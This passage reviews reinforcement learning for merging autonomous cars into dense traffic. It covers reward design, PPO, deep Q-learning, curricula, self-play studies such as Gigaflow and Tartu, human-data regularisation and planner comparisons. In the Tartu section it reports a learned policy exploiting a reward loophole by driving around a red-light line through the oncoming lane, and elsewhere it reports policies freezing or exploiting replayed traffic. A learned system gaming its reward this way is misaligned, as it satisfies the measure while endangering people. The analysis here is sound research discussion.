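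As an illustration, the penalty could be 0.2 per metre of offset from the target centreline and 0.1 per metre per second below the desired speed. A stationary car 3.5 metres from the centreline, with a desired speed of 3 metres per second, would then receive a penalty of 0.7 + 0.3 = 1 at each step. To keep the example simple, we assume that the reward is −1 at every step until the car reaches the target lane and +1 at every step there, and we ignore discounting and the dead-end term.

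| Outcome | Reward as described | With a crash penalty of 200 | With 2 added to every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash after 10 steps | −10 | −210 | 10 |
| Merge after 60 steps, then 25 steps in the lane | −35 | −35 | 135 |
| Wait for all 200 steps | −200 | −200 | 200 |

In the first column, an immediate crash scores better than waiting or even a successful merge, so a policy that maximised this reward would learn to crash immediately. A discount factor of 0.99 changes the totals to about −10, −33 and −87 but leaves the order the same.

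The trained policy did not do this. It merged successfully in at least 80 per cent of each kind of test run, so the actual weights, the dead-end function or some detail missing from the paper must have made merging worthwhile. But an engineer who copied the formula and guessed the weights could easily get the results in the first column.

Making every reward positive, as in the last column, gives the crash the lowest score, but waiting beats merging because a successful merge ends the episode and stops the rewards. The notes *reward redesign*, from a small project on driving around a ring road, compare the two kinds of reward and conclude that no fixed crash penalty is reliable when all the other rewards are negative, because the size needed depends on episode length and reward scale. A direct remedy is to reward the completed merge, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*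 (2026) does for cars joining from a ramp.

A penalty of 200 puts the three outcomes in the right order but still tolerates far too much risk. If p is the probability that an attempt succeeds and it otherwise ends in a crash after 10 steps, attempting and waiting have equal value when

−35p − 210(1 − p) = −200

which gives p = 0.057. The car would rather attempt a merge with a 94 per cent chance of a crash than wait. To make it wait unless the merge is at least 99 per cent likely to succeed, the penalty has to be about 16,500.

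Knox and colleagues made this kind of calculation for published driving rewards. Of the nine they could evaluate, seven scored a trip that ends in a crash halfway higher than leaving the car parked. None of the nine required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The calculation takes minutes and needs no training run, but it requires the complete specification, and only one of the ten papers they studied most closely thoroughly described the reward, discount factor, episode endings and time step. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards apart from the manual checks that Knox and colleagues proposed.

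Early in training, a very large collision penalty can teach the policy to wait instead of trying to merge. With the penalty of 16,500, a policy that crashes in half of its attempts would average about −8,300 per attempt, compared with −200 for waiting. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

### From rewards to better actions

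A policy-gradient method changes the network's parameters, written θ, so as to raise the average total reward. That average is a sum over all possible runs:

J = Σ P(run) × R(run)

P is the probability of a run under the present policy, and R is its total reward. The gradient of J, written ∇J, gives the direction in which to change the parameters. Because ∇P = P × ∇log P, it equals

∇J = Σ P(run) × ∇log P(run) × R(run)

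The probability of a run is a product of three kinds of factor: the chance of the starting scene, the policy's probability for each action, and the chance of each response from the world. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log P(run) = log P(start) + Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ) + Σ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy chooses action aₜ in situation sₜ. The last sum contains the behaviour of the other drivers. It does not depend on θ, since changing the network does not change how a driver responds to a given action, and so its gradient is zero. The starting scene drops out for the same reason. This leaves

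∇J = average over runs of [Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)] × R(run)

The program can estimate the policy update from recorded runs without knowing the rule by which drivers yield, so the method is model-free. The update makes every action in a high-scoring run more likely and every action in a low-scoring run less likely.

This estimate is correct on average but very noisy. A run may contain one well-timed nudge and 59 steps that made no difference, yet the total reward credits all of them equally. The value network reduces the noise by supplying an expectation to compare against. At each step, the program calculates

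surprise = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where V is the value network's estimate. Suppose it expects −30 from the present situation. The ego-vehicle edges towards the left lane and loses 1 for the step, but the follower slows, and the estimate for the new situation is −25. Without discounting, the surprise is −1 − 25 + 30 = 4, so the nudge went better than expected. If the follower had closed the gap and the new estimate were −40, the surprise would have been −11.

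The advantage A of an action adds the surprise at that step to the surprises at later steps, which get progressively less weight. It replaces the total reward in the gradient. Training also adjusts the value network to reduce the squared difference between its estimates and the rewards that followed. The nine ego features do not include the time remaining, so the network cannot distinguish 30 seconds left from one, and its estimates are less accurate near the time limit.

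### Limiting each update

After one update, the recorded runs no longer match the new policy. Discarding them is wasteful, but repeated updates on the same data can change the policy so much that it stops working. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) proposed proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which reuses each batch several times while discouraging large changes to the policy. By 2024, PPO was one of the most popular algorithms of its kind, according to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024).

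For each recorded action, PPO compares its probability under the new and old policies:

ρ = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

It then maximises the average of

min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

For the nudge with an advantage of 4, the objective rises as the action becomes more likely, until ρ reaches 1.2 and the objective reaches 4.8. Raising ρ further leaves the objective at 4.8. For the nudge with an advantage of −11, making the action less likely stops raising the objective once ρ falls to 0.8. Taking the minimum ensures that changes for the worse always count in full. If an update accidentally raised ρ for this second nudge to 1.5, the objective would be −16.5 rather than the clipped −13.2, and the next update would push ρ back down.

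Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy received 0 and the best result 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any other limit, the average was −0.39, worse than a random policy. The best alternative limit, an adjustable penalty on the overall change in the policy, averaged 0.74.

To train the merging policy, an engineer would run many copies of the simulation with the current network, calculate the advantages, and update the network in small batches over several passes through the data. The program then discards the data and collects more with the updated network. An optional bonus for varied actions helps keep the policy from settling too early on one way of driving.

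### Deep Q-learning instead

The ramp policy uses deep Q-learning, which learns a value Q for each action. The program has to compare all the actions to find the one with the highest value. This is easy with seven actions, but with continuous jerk and steering, finding the highest value is an optimisation problem at every step. Schulman and colleagues noted in 2017 that nobody had shown deep Q-learning to work well on standard continuous control tasks.

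Deep Q-learning makes better use of old experience than PPO does. Bouton and colleagues kept the latest 400,000 steps in a buffer and sampled from it repeatedly, favouring steps from which the network had more to learn. Old steps remain usable because each update depends on what an action led to, regardless of which version of the policy chose it. PPO needs recent data because its gradient is an average over runs of the current policy.

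The ramp policy explored by sometimes choosing an action at random. Bouton and colleagues reduced the share of random actions to 1 per cent over the first half of training. Training for three million steps took about 40 minutes. This approach is simpler than PPO for a ramp with a few speed choices. When the car has to steer into a lane at an unspecified point, PPO with continuous actions avoids having to choose a set of manoeuvres in advance.

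### Learning to stand still

When Bouton and colleagues trained a policy directly in dense traffic, it learned to avoid collisions by staying on the ramp and never merging. Their reward function does not penalize waiting, and an untrained car seldom times its approach well enough for a driver to yield. Its attempts therefore end in crashes more often than in successful merges, and the policy soon comes to favor stopping. Once the car stops regularly, it rarely meets a driver who would have let it in, so the policy continues to underestimate the value of trying to merge.

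Bouton and colleagues solved this problem with a curriculum, a sequence of training tasks of increasing difficulty. They first put 5 to 12 cars on the 150-metre main road and later 10 to 14. With 5 cars, the average gap is 26 metres, and even a clumsy approach often succeeds, so the policy learns that merging is rewarded before it has to learn how to get room. They considered a reward for moving forward at each step but found the curriculum more practical, because a more complicated reward needs more tuning.

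The reward used by Saxena and colleagues also counters this failure, because standing still in the wrong lane incurs a penalty at every step. But the same penalty can give the policy an incentive to crash. An engineer who increases it to prevent freezing should repeat the comparison of crashing, merging and waiting.

Failure to merge remains common in recent work. In *CARGO*, a November 2026 study of cooperative driving, many episodes in dense traffic end with neither a collision nor a merge. Its new method merged in 31 per cent of high-density episodes, compared with 19 per cent for the best earlier method. A falling collision rate is therefore not enough to show that training is working, and engineers should also track how often the car merges and how often it runs out of time.

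### Probing the target lane

The trained policy of Saxena and colleagues repeatedly tests whether drivers in the target lane will make room. The ego-vehicle edges towards the lane line beside a gap and continues into the lane if the car behind the gap slows and the gap widens. Otherwise, it moves back or holds its position, then tries again at the same gap or another one.

If the reward weights penalize a crash heavily enough, edging over and waiting for a response is worth more than staying put or driving straight in, even though the reward has no term for probing. Edging over immediately reduces the offset penalty and brings the ego-vehicle into the follower's field of view, where the simulated driver may brake. If the driver brakes, the value of continuing rises; otherwise, continuing leads towards a collision and the loss of the rewards in the target lane.

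Unlike some planners, the policy does not calculate the value of information, although its behavior looks like a deliberate test of the other driver. Simply reacting to the present scene can produce the same movements: steer left when there is some space, continue if the follower is falling back, and steer right if the follower is too close.

It is harder to establish whether the network infers how willing a driver is to yield. Bouton and colleagues suggested that the ramp policy does, because it coped much better without this information than the tree-search planners did. The merging policy's success with both cooperative and aggressive drivers is consistent with such inference, but there is a simpler explanation. A policy that pushed in far enough would make even uncooperative simulated drivers brake, without inferring anything. Adding an explicit estimate of cooperativeness also reduced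 the ramp network's collisions, so the network had not fully inferred it.

Seeing only one snapshot also limits what either network can infer. In the simulation by Saxena and colleagues, drivers do not respond to the ego-vehicle until it edges over, so before then their speeds and gaps give little or no indication of how cooperative they are. Afterwards, the network can detect that a driver has slowed, but this is evidence only that the driver is yielding at that moment, not that they will remain willing to yield.

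For the same reason, the policy cannot take an earlier refusal into account. Once the ego-vehicle has moved back and the traffic has settled, the observation may be the same as before the attempt, and the policy may probe the same driver again. Repeated probing works in the simulation, but a human driver may keep refusing. A policy with some memory could learn to try the next gap instead.

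## Training against copies of the policy and fitting it to human drivers

Hand-written drivers don't change as the policy improves, so more training may only make the policy better at exploiting them. An engineer can add other kinds of driver but has to think of each one first. Many researchers therefore fill the road with learned drivers, either earlier versions of the policy or copies of the current one. These drivers improve along with the policy, so a trick that works early in training may stop working later.

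Simulated drivers can also come from recordings of human traffic. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* points out that dangerous encounters are very rare in such recordings, whereas self-play keeps producing new ones. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, adds that neither rule-based nor replayed traffic responds to the ego-vehicle as real drivers do. Learned drivers do respond to it, but they learn how from one another rather than from human drivers.

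### Level-k training

Bouton and colleagues tried a small version of this idea in their 2020 study. They used level-k reasoning from behavioural game theory, which assumes that people think only a few steps ahead about one another. A level-0 driver follows a simple rule, a level-1 driver responds as well as possible to level-0 drivers, a level-2 driver responds as well as possible to level-1 drivers, and so on.

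The road has two lanes, and a broken-down car blocks the bottom one. Drivers in the bottom lane have to merge into the top lane, where drivers only have to keep going. Odd levels learn to merge and even levels learn to keep their lane. Level-0 drivers do both, using the Intelligent Driver Model with a random chance of yielding, and MOBIL for lane changes. For each level k from 1 to 5, the program then does the following:

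1. It draws a level between 0 and k − 1 at random for each of the other cars.
2. It fills the bottom lane with merging drivers and the top lane with lane-keeping drivers of those levels.
3. It trains the level-k policy in this traffic by deep Q-learning, starting from the network of the previous level that had the same task.

The level-3 driver here meets a mixture of level-0 and level-2 drivers in the top lane, rather than only level-2 drivers as in the textbook version, so it cannot specialise in beating one kind of opponent. Each level took an hour to train on a single processor.

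The learned lane-keepers have no built-in rule for yielding. They lose 1 for a collision and 0.001 per decision for each metre per second by which they miss their desired speed. If letting a car in slows a driver by 2 metres per second for five seconds, or ten decisions, the penalty is 10 × 0.002 = 0.02. Ignoring discounting, which gives delays more weight, yielding increases the driver's expected reward whenever it lowers the chance of a collision by more than 2 percentage points. A merging car that pushes in creates at least that much risk, so these drivers have a strong reason to let it in. The next merging policy then trains among these drivers.

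Bouton and colleagues tested each policy in 500 runs against every level of traffic, using dense traffic of 50 cars with gaps of 1 to 6 metres. All three merging policies succeeded in more than 90 per cent of runs at every traffic level, far better than the hand-written level-0 driver. The level-3 and level-5 policies did better than level 1 in higher-level traffic, including with drivers of levels they had never met, but level 5 was hardly better than level 3.

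Every learned policy still collided in more than 2 per cent of runs, even though a separate rule handled braking for the car ahead. At that rate, 500 runs contain only about 10 collisions, which is consistent with a true rate between 1 and 3.7 per cent. The experiment therefore can't rank the levels by safety.

The paper also states that standard reinforcement learning would fail at this task, but level 1, which it describes as standard reinforcement learning, exceeded 90 per cent too. The benefit of the extra levels is better performance among unfamiliar drivers, all of whom derive from the same hand-written level-0 rule.

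### Gigaflow

In Gigaflow, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues trained a policy among copies of itself that at first drove more or less at random, with no hand-written starting point. The simulator runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors. In each world it scatters vehicles over one of eight maps, which it stretches, shears and mirrors, and gives each vehicle a destination and up to three waypoints. It simulates 42 years of driving per hour. The full run of 1.6 billion kilometres took under ten days and, at the stated price of less than $5 per million kilometres, cost less than $8,000.

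Gigaflow draws new reward weights for every driver in every episode, because if all the drivers behaved alike, the policy would learn to deal with only one kind of driver.

| Part of the reward | Range of the weight | A driver at the low end |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for a collision | 0 to 3, plus 0.1 for each metre per second | Has little to lose from a slow collision |
| Penalty for crossing a stop line at red | 0 to 1 | Runs red lights |
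| Penalty for harsh acceleration or jerk | 0 to 0.1 | Brakes and swerves hard |
| Reward for following the lane's direction | 0.00025 to 0.025 | May drive against the traffic |

At 3 metres per second, a collision reduces one driver's reward by 0.3 and another's by 3.3, while reaching a goal adds 1 for either driver. The first driver therefore has much less reason to brake for a merging car. The collision weight plays the same role as the hidden cooperativeness value in the Honda simulators, except that no hand-written rule determines when a driver yields. The ego-vehicle can't observe its neighbours' weights, so it has to be prepared for both kinds of driver.

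Cusumano-Towner and colleagues wanted a defensive driver whose safety does not depend on other drivers' cooperation, so they occasionally blinded up to 5 per cent of drivers to other vehicles and had up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason. The affected drivers receive no information about their defect, and the program leaves their experience out of the training data. It also discards about 80 per cent of the remaining steps, mostly uneventful driving from which the network has little to learn.

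The trained policy beat specialised systems on three public benchmarks, but its best-known result is an average of 17.5 years of driving, or 3 million kilometres, between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured this in traffic made up entirely of copies of the policy, 50 to a world, all with the collision weight at its maximum. They also removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion, restored ordinary traffic lights, and made each driver perceive its vehicle as 10 centimetres larger on every side. They compare the result with one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres for American drivers. Those drivers share the road with other people, some of them careless, so the comparison does not show that the policy would be safer on a street.

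### Did Gigaflow merge into gaps shorter than a car?

In the closest test, an obstruction closed all but one lane of a motorway and the cars had to merge. After a billion training steps, only the cars that started on the right got through. The cars began to merge at around 5 billion steps, and all of them got through reliably after 100 billion, roughly a day of computing. In a second test, three streams of traffic had to merge into one without traffic lights, and the policy mastered this only towards the end of the full run of a trillion steps.

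Neither test establishes that the policy can merge into gaps shorter than a car. The paper gives no gap lengths, and it counts getting past the bottleneck as success. Cars queueing for a single lane probably close to within a metre or two of each other, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe cars taking turns in zipper merges and manoeuvring tightly in traffic jams. But every driver in the bottleneck was a copy of the same policy, so the test shows that the copies can make room for one another.

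Training traffic, too, was dense only in places. The smallest map has 4 kilometres of lane, so the maximum of 150 vehicles would average 27 metres of lane each. In the merging scene of Saxena and colleagues, a car and its gap take up less than 6 metres. Queues that dense can form in Gigaflow at junctions and obstructions, but the paper does not report how much of the training took place in them.

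### Conventions that people do not share

Suppose the ego-vehicle has a front wheel over the line, just ahead of the follower. Both get through if the ego-vehicle enters and the follower slows, or if the ego-vehicle waits and the follower drives on. If both go, they collide, and if both hold back, neither makes progress. Copies of one policy can settle on either of the outcomes in which both get through. Once they have, no copy gains by deviating, and the reward does not favour the outcome local drivers are used to.

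Driving is partly a game of coordination, and Cornelisse and colleagues warn that self-play can lead to "alien" conventions that work perfectly well among copies of the policy but badly with people. A policy rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may even learn to get there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Researchers had already seen self-play produce such conventions in the cooperative card game Hanabi and the board game Diplomacy. Chess does not have this problem, because a strong move is strong against any opponent.

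When merging, a policy trained against copies of itself may learn to enter without waiting for a response. If the copies slow for a car over the line 99 times in 100, this habit carries a 1 per cent risk each time. If human drivers slow only 80 times in 100, the risk rises to 20 per cent, and a self-play test would not reveal the increase.

Random reward weights make this less likely, since some drivers in the population refuse to yield. But the weights change only the drivers' rewards, and every driver still uses the same network. *SHRED* points out that even Gigaflow's pedestrians and cyclists follow the same equations of motion as the cars and choose goals the same way.

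### What happened in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues used Gigaflow's method to train two networks on their map of Tartu, which has 436 kilometres of lanes. They randomised the reward weights and added some hidden variation in grip, steering and acceleration. Each network had about 600,000 parameters, a tenth of Gigaflow's size, and trained for eight to ten days on one graphics processor. One trained on 630 years of driving and the other, a slower transformer, on 57 years, compared with 9,500 years for Gigaflow.

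Both fell well short of Gigaflow. On standard test routes in CARLA, a simulator with scripted traffic, they scored 30 and 29 out of 100, against Gigaflow's 93. In Waymax, which rebuilds scenes recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo, they collided in 4.3 and 2.2 per cent of scenes, against 0.43 per cent for Gigaflow. Smaller networks and less training may explain much of the gap, so the scores are weak evidence about self-play itself. The individual failures are more informative, because Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of them and sorted them by cause.

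Some of the failures came from loopholes in the reward. The training simulator represents a red light as a line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalises a car for crossing it. The transformer policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane and drive around the end of the line. This accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the others arose because CARLA and the training simulator differ on what counts as running a light. Gigaflow hardly ever ran red lights despite having a very similar penalty, and Sisask and colleagues do not know why.

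The clearest example of a private convention involved right of way. The researchers staged 63 conflicts between a car on a main road and a car on a side road behind a yield line, timed so that the two would collide if both held their speed. Copies of the transformer policy drove both cars and never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of the conflicts. Hiding the yield line from the network changed the outcome in only one of the 63.

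The copies had evidently learned to settle who goes first by some cue other than the law. A person on the main road would normally expect the side-road car to wait. A policy trained in this traffic learns that drivers with priority give it up more often than not, which prepares it poorly for merging in front of human drivers who have priority. This is hard to correct with a reward because Sisask and colleagues have not found a general way to determine whether a car has yielded.

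They also conclude that their policies rely too heavily on other drivers' cooperation. Several observations support this:

- In about a tenth of the Waymax failures they inspected, the ego-vehicle moved into another car's lane and that car hit it from the side or from behind.
- In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to pass a car while another approached. Both braked in time, then stood facing each other, and neither made way.
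- In 49 per cent of collisions late in training, one of the drivers had a collision weight below 0.1. Such drivers are involved in only about a fifth of all pairings, and a high weight for the other driver made little difference.

The last observation suggests that care on one side could not make up for a lack of it on the other, but an ego-vehicle among human drivers needs to compensate when they are careless.

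The Tartu traffic was also too sparse to teach dense merging. Each episode places 32 cars in a 200-metre square, at least 15 metres apart. Even if that distance is measured from centre to centre, two 4-metre cars in the same lane start with a gap of at least 11 metres, more than twice the 5 metres an ego-vehicle needs. Queues can form later, but each episode ends within 40 seconds.

Sisask and colleagues started a car in the wrong lane before a turn 128 times, and it reached the correct lane in all but one case. Before left turns, though, it changed lanes only 1 to 3 seconds ahead. Changing lanes this late would be harmful in the scene with the left turn, because a gap may not open in time. In the earlier example, the 2.7-metre gap took 2.8 seconds to open after the follower had begun to brake.

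### Half an hour of human driving

Human data offers a way to choose between conventions without writing a reward for each. Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a network to imitate people, using recordings from Waymo's vehicles under the control of human drivers. Then they trained a second network by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. To the usual loss of proximal policy optimisation, they added a penalty for straying from the imitator:

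penalty = 0.075 × Σ h(a) ln[h(a)/π(a)]

Here h(a) is the probability that the imitator assigns to action a in the present situation, and π(a) is the policy's probability for the same action. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two agree. Suppose the imitator holds back with probability 0.7 and edges over with probability 0.3, while the policy has these at 0.1 and 0.9. The sum is

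0.7 ln(0.7/0.1) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.9) = 1.03

and the penalty is 0.077. At 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty would be only 0.002. The policy can still depart from the imitator where the reward is worth it, but when two conventions earn the same reward, the penalty favours the human one.

In testing, the policy drove one car in each of 10,000 recorded scenes it had not trained on, while all the other cars repeated their recorded movements.

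| Human data used | None | 30 minutes | 3 hours | 30 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At-fault collisions | 2.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| All collisions | 2.7% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Left the road | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Reached the goal without either | 96.7% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds and made them milder. The share of these collisions that changed the car's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from 23 per cent to 2 per cent. The imitator alone, with 30 minutes of data, reached its goal cleanly in only 37 per cent of scenes. The driving skill therefore came from self-play, and the human data influenced the driving style.

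The overall success rate barely changed because the car left the road more often. A collision counts as at-fault only if the other vehicle is in front at the moment of impact and the tested car is moving towards it. This excludes collisions in which the tested car cuts in too closely and the vehicle behind runs into it, which is one of the most likely ways for a dense merge to go wrong. Collisions outside the at-fault category rose from about 0.6 to 1.3 per cent with 30 minutes of data, then fell back to 0.6 per cent with 30 hours.

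The regularised policy also took 64 steps on average to finish, compared with 38, kept longer distances and avoided cutting in. This suits ordinary traffic, but a car that never cuts in may never merge into a dense lane. Half an hour of data consists of 200 nine-second scenes, few of which can show a driver forcing a way into a packed lane. The imitator's outputs in that situation therefore have little data behind them, and the penalty still pulls the policy towards them.

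### What replayed drivers can and cannot show

A replayed driver follows the recorded path at the recorded times, whatever the ego-vehicle does. The result of a merge depends on whether the ego-vehicle's original driver merged there in the recording.

| In the recording | What the policy does | In the replay | With a live driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The follower let the car in | Merges at the same moment | The gap opens on time | Probably the same |
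| The follower let the car in | Stays in the middle of its lane | The gap opens anyway | The gap might never open |
| Nobody merged | Edges into the lane | The follower drives into it | The follower might brake |
| Nobody merged | Waits | The gap stays closed | Probably the same |

Replay is a fair test of whether the policy can recognise an existing gap, reach it in time and keep clear of cars that move as people drove them. It also exposes a policy that relies on others to make way, since replayed drivers never do. It cannot test negotiation. In the second row, the policy benefits from a gap it did nothing to create, and in the third, it is held responsible for a collision that a person reacting to it might easily have prevented.

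A policy can also achieve a low collision rate in replay by learning that replayed cars never react. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained policies directly against replayed traffic, the at-fault collision rate in replay fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 per cent, lower than for any policy in the table. The rate rose to between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent when the same policies drove among copies of themselves.

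The researchers also picked the 200 scenes in which the recorded car's path crossed other paths most often, and ran each policy ten times in each scene. With replayed drivers, the at-fault collision rate was 4.9 per cent without human data and between 2.1 and 2.8 per cent with 30 minutes or more. They then switched to Intelligent Driver Model drivers who, unlike the replayed ones, brake for a car in front. The rate was 3.8 per cent without human data, 2.8 per cent with 30 minutes and 3.6 per cent with three hours, and the difference between the first two could be chance. The benefit of human data is therefore much less certain among drivers who react.

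Even these scenes may include few dense merges, because the selection method has an optional filter that ignores paths crossing at a shallow angle, as they do in a lane change. Cornelisse and colleagues attribute the higher collision rates to training scenes with few difficult encounters.

### Drivers who are both human-like and reactive

With better simulated drivers, researchers would not have to choose between realistic ones that cannot react and reactive ones that follow a formula. Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) tried to build such drivers in *SPACeR*. They also anchor self-play to human driving, but their anchor is a large network trained on a large dataset of recorded traffic. The network sees the whole scene and assigns a probability to each of 200 short movements a driver could make next. The policy is tiny, with about 65,000 parameters, and sees only its surroundings.

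The anchor acts on the policy through a reward term and a divergence penalty. The reward term is proportional to the logarithm of each movement's probability under the anchor, which is −1.6 for a probability of 0.2 and −6.9 for 0.001. The divergence penalty takes the two distributions in the opposite order from the one that Cornelisse and colleagues use. This order penalises the policy most for movements that people almost never make, so it discourages strange manoeuvres when merging. Their order is harshest when the policy neglects movements that people do make, which discourages it from giving up on manoeuvres that people use to merge.

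Chang and colleagues' drivers scored 0.741 on a benchmark of how closely simulated traffic resembles Waymo's recordings, compared with 0.710 for plain self-play and 0.766 for the best pure imitator. The simulation ran about ten times as fast with these drivers as with the imitators. When Chang and colleagues used them as traffic for testing planners, the drivers reacted better than imitators and caused fewer collisions that were not the planner's fault.

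Cornelisse and colleagues object that pedestrians and cyclists in the main experiments followed their recordings during training, so some of the human-likeness may come from practising among real human movements. The benchmark also averages over eight-second scenes of ordinary traffic, so a simulated driver could score well on it and still let cars into a 2-metre gap much more or less often than people do.

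### When self-play makes little difference

In *DriveZero*, Xiaomi's engineers normally train the policy among vehicles that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, with pedestrians replayed from recordings. In the self-play version, the policy also drives some of the vehicles around it. Self-play improved results on the nuPlan benchmark only slightly. *DriveZero* attributes this to nuPlan's own traffic, which also follows the Intelligent Driver Model and so does not reward more natural interaction. The engineers still chose self-play for the version they put on real roads.

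Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. The motorway experiments in *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* showed that a test in Intelligent Driver Model traffic can detect the benefit of training among other kinds of driver. Perhaps copies of a policy that was itself trained among rule-based drivers add little variety.

For dense merging, a mixture of opponents looks more promising than any single kind. Cornelisse and colleagues suggest replacing some copies of the policy with the human imitator, making some drivers blind to others, and finishing with training against recorded drivers, who do not respond. This final stage would suit a merging policy that has learned to count on being let in, because its only safe move against recorded drivers is to back out.

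## Comparing the trained policy with planners in simulation

Saxena and colleagues ran what is still the most direct comparison between a learned merging policy and planners in traffic whose gaps are shorter than a car, using their own benchmark. Their policy merged far more often than a simple planner. It merged less often than SGAN+MPC, the interaction-aware planner of Bae and colleagues, but took less time. These results should be interpreted carefully because the methods were not all judged by the same success rule, and Saxena and colleagues do not report how the failed runs ended.

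### The benchmark and the planners

Each run has 60 cars on a three-lane road, with gaps of 0.5 to 3 metres. The usual 40-second limit applies, and success still requires 5 seconds in the target lane. Half of the tests use moving traffic and half use stop-and-go traffic. The other drivers are cooperative, aggressive or a random mixture. Saxena and colleagues say they ran each method 100 times in each setting.

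The simple planner picks a point in the target lane, a fixed distance ahead, and computes a 6-second trajectory that ends as close to that point as possible. It drives the first step if its collision check succeeds and brakes fully otherwise. It has three settings:

- the distance to the target point, from one to five car lengths
- the share of the trajectory to check for collisions, which is the first state only, 10 per cent, 25 per cent, 50 per cent or all of it
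- the forecast for the other cars, which either stand still or hold their speed

Saxena and colleagues tried all 50 combinations and published the best two. Both aim three car lengths (12 metres) ahead and assume constant speed. One checks half of the trajectory and the other a quarter.

SGAN+MPC appears only in the stop-and-go tests. Its runs counted as successes as soon as the car entered the target lane. The 99 and 81 per cent in the table below match the figures Bae and colleagues had published for their own tests, so Saxena and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the planner.

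| Traffic | Other drivers | Policy | Simple planner, half checked | Simple planner, quarter checked | SGAN+MPC, easier rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Cooperative | 90% | 28% | 36% | – |
| Moving | Mixed | 90.5% | 31% | 24% | – |
| Moving | Aggressive | 87% | 23% | 18% | – |
| Stop-and-go | Cooperative | 85.5% | 23% | 26% | 99% |
| Stop-and-go | Mixed | 87% | 21% | 22% | 97% |
| Stop-and-go | Aggressive | 80% | 20% | 21% | 81% |

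For the successful runs, Saxena and colleagues also give the average time to merge and the average of the closest distance to another car.

| Traffic | Other drivers | Policy | Simple planner, half checked | Simple planner, quarter checked | SGAN+MPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | Cooperative | 11.7 s, 0.38 m | 19.6 s, 0.37 m | 14.3 s, 0.36 m | – |
| Moving | Mixed | 11.1 s, 0.32 m | 14.8 s, 0.39 m | 11.7 s, 0.43 m | – |
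| Moving | Aggressive | 11.5 s, 0.30 m | 14.7 s, 0.42 m | 10.7 s, 0.31 m | – |
| Stop-and-go | Cooperative | 16.4 s, 0.38 m | 16.5 s, 0.50 m | 14.7 s, 0.38 m | 24.0 s, 0.49 m |
| Stop-and-go | Mixed | 18.0 s, 0.35 m | 19.9 s, 0.44 m | 8.4 s, 0.32 m | 25.8 s, 0.42 m |
| Stop-and-go | Aggressive | 18.0 s, 0.37 m | 14.5 s, 0.38 m | 8.7 s, 0.39 m | 29.3 s, 0.30 m |

The policy took 5 to 7 seconds longer in stop-and-go traffic and succeeded slightly less often, even though stopping cars open gaps that should make merging easier. This may be because cars in the ego-vehicle's lane also stop, so the ego-vehicle cannot always reach a gap before it closes.

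Saxena and colleagues also compared the policy with the two simple planners in 60 further tests, varying the number of cars and the gaps between them. The policy lost only once, by 93.5 to 95 per cent, in moving traffic with 60 cars and 8-metre gaps. This is consistent with the size of the gaps, which are long enough to enter without anyone yielding.

### What the averages leave out

A failed run may have ended in a collision, off the road, at the dead end or at the time limit, and the paper does not report these outcomes separately. The policy failed in 20 per cent of runs among aggressive drivers, and nearly all of those failures may have been crashes or nearly all may have been safe waits. The 80 per cent success rate therefore does not show whether the policy would only be a nuisance on a street or would be too dangerous to allow there.

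The merge times favour a planner that completes only the easy merges. Suppose one planner merges in 20 of 100 runs, where an opening appears early, and takes 8 seconds each time. A second planner merges just as quickly in those 20 runs, and also merges in 60 harder ones after 20 seconds. Its average is

(20 × 8 + 60 × 20)/80 = 17 seconds

so it looks half as fast, although it was never slower. The quarter-checking planner's 8.4 seconds in mixed stop-and-go traffic probably has the same cause, since it merged in only 22 per cent of those runs. If every failure counts as the full 40 seconds, its average is 33 seconds and the policy's is 21.

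The merge-time comparison with SGAN+MPC is more robust. The policy merged 8 to 11 seconds faster, even though its times appear to include the 5 seconds in the new lane and the planner's do not. If both were timed the same way, the gap would be larger.

The success rates are harder to compare. If a run ends when the car enters the lane, there is no way to tell whether the car would have collided or drifted out again in the next 5 seconds. Under the stricter rule, SGAN+MPC's success rate could be anywhere from the published figure to well below the policy's. Saxena and colleagues write in their abstract that the policy outperforms both planners, but it outperforms SGAN+MPC only on merge time.

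The closest distances also cover only successful runs, so they exclude every crash. They averaged 0.3 to 0.4 metres, which is close even at walking pace. The standard deviation of about 0.2 metres suggests that some successful merges left only about 10 centimetres. But the cars in this traffic start as little as half a metre apart, so no method could have kept a comfortable distance throughout.

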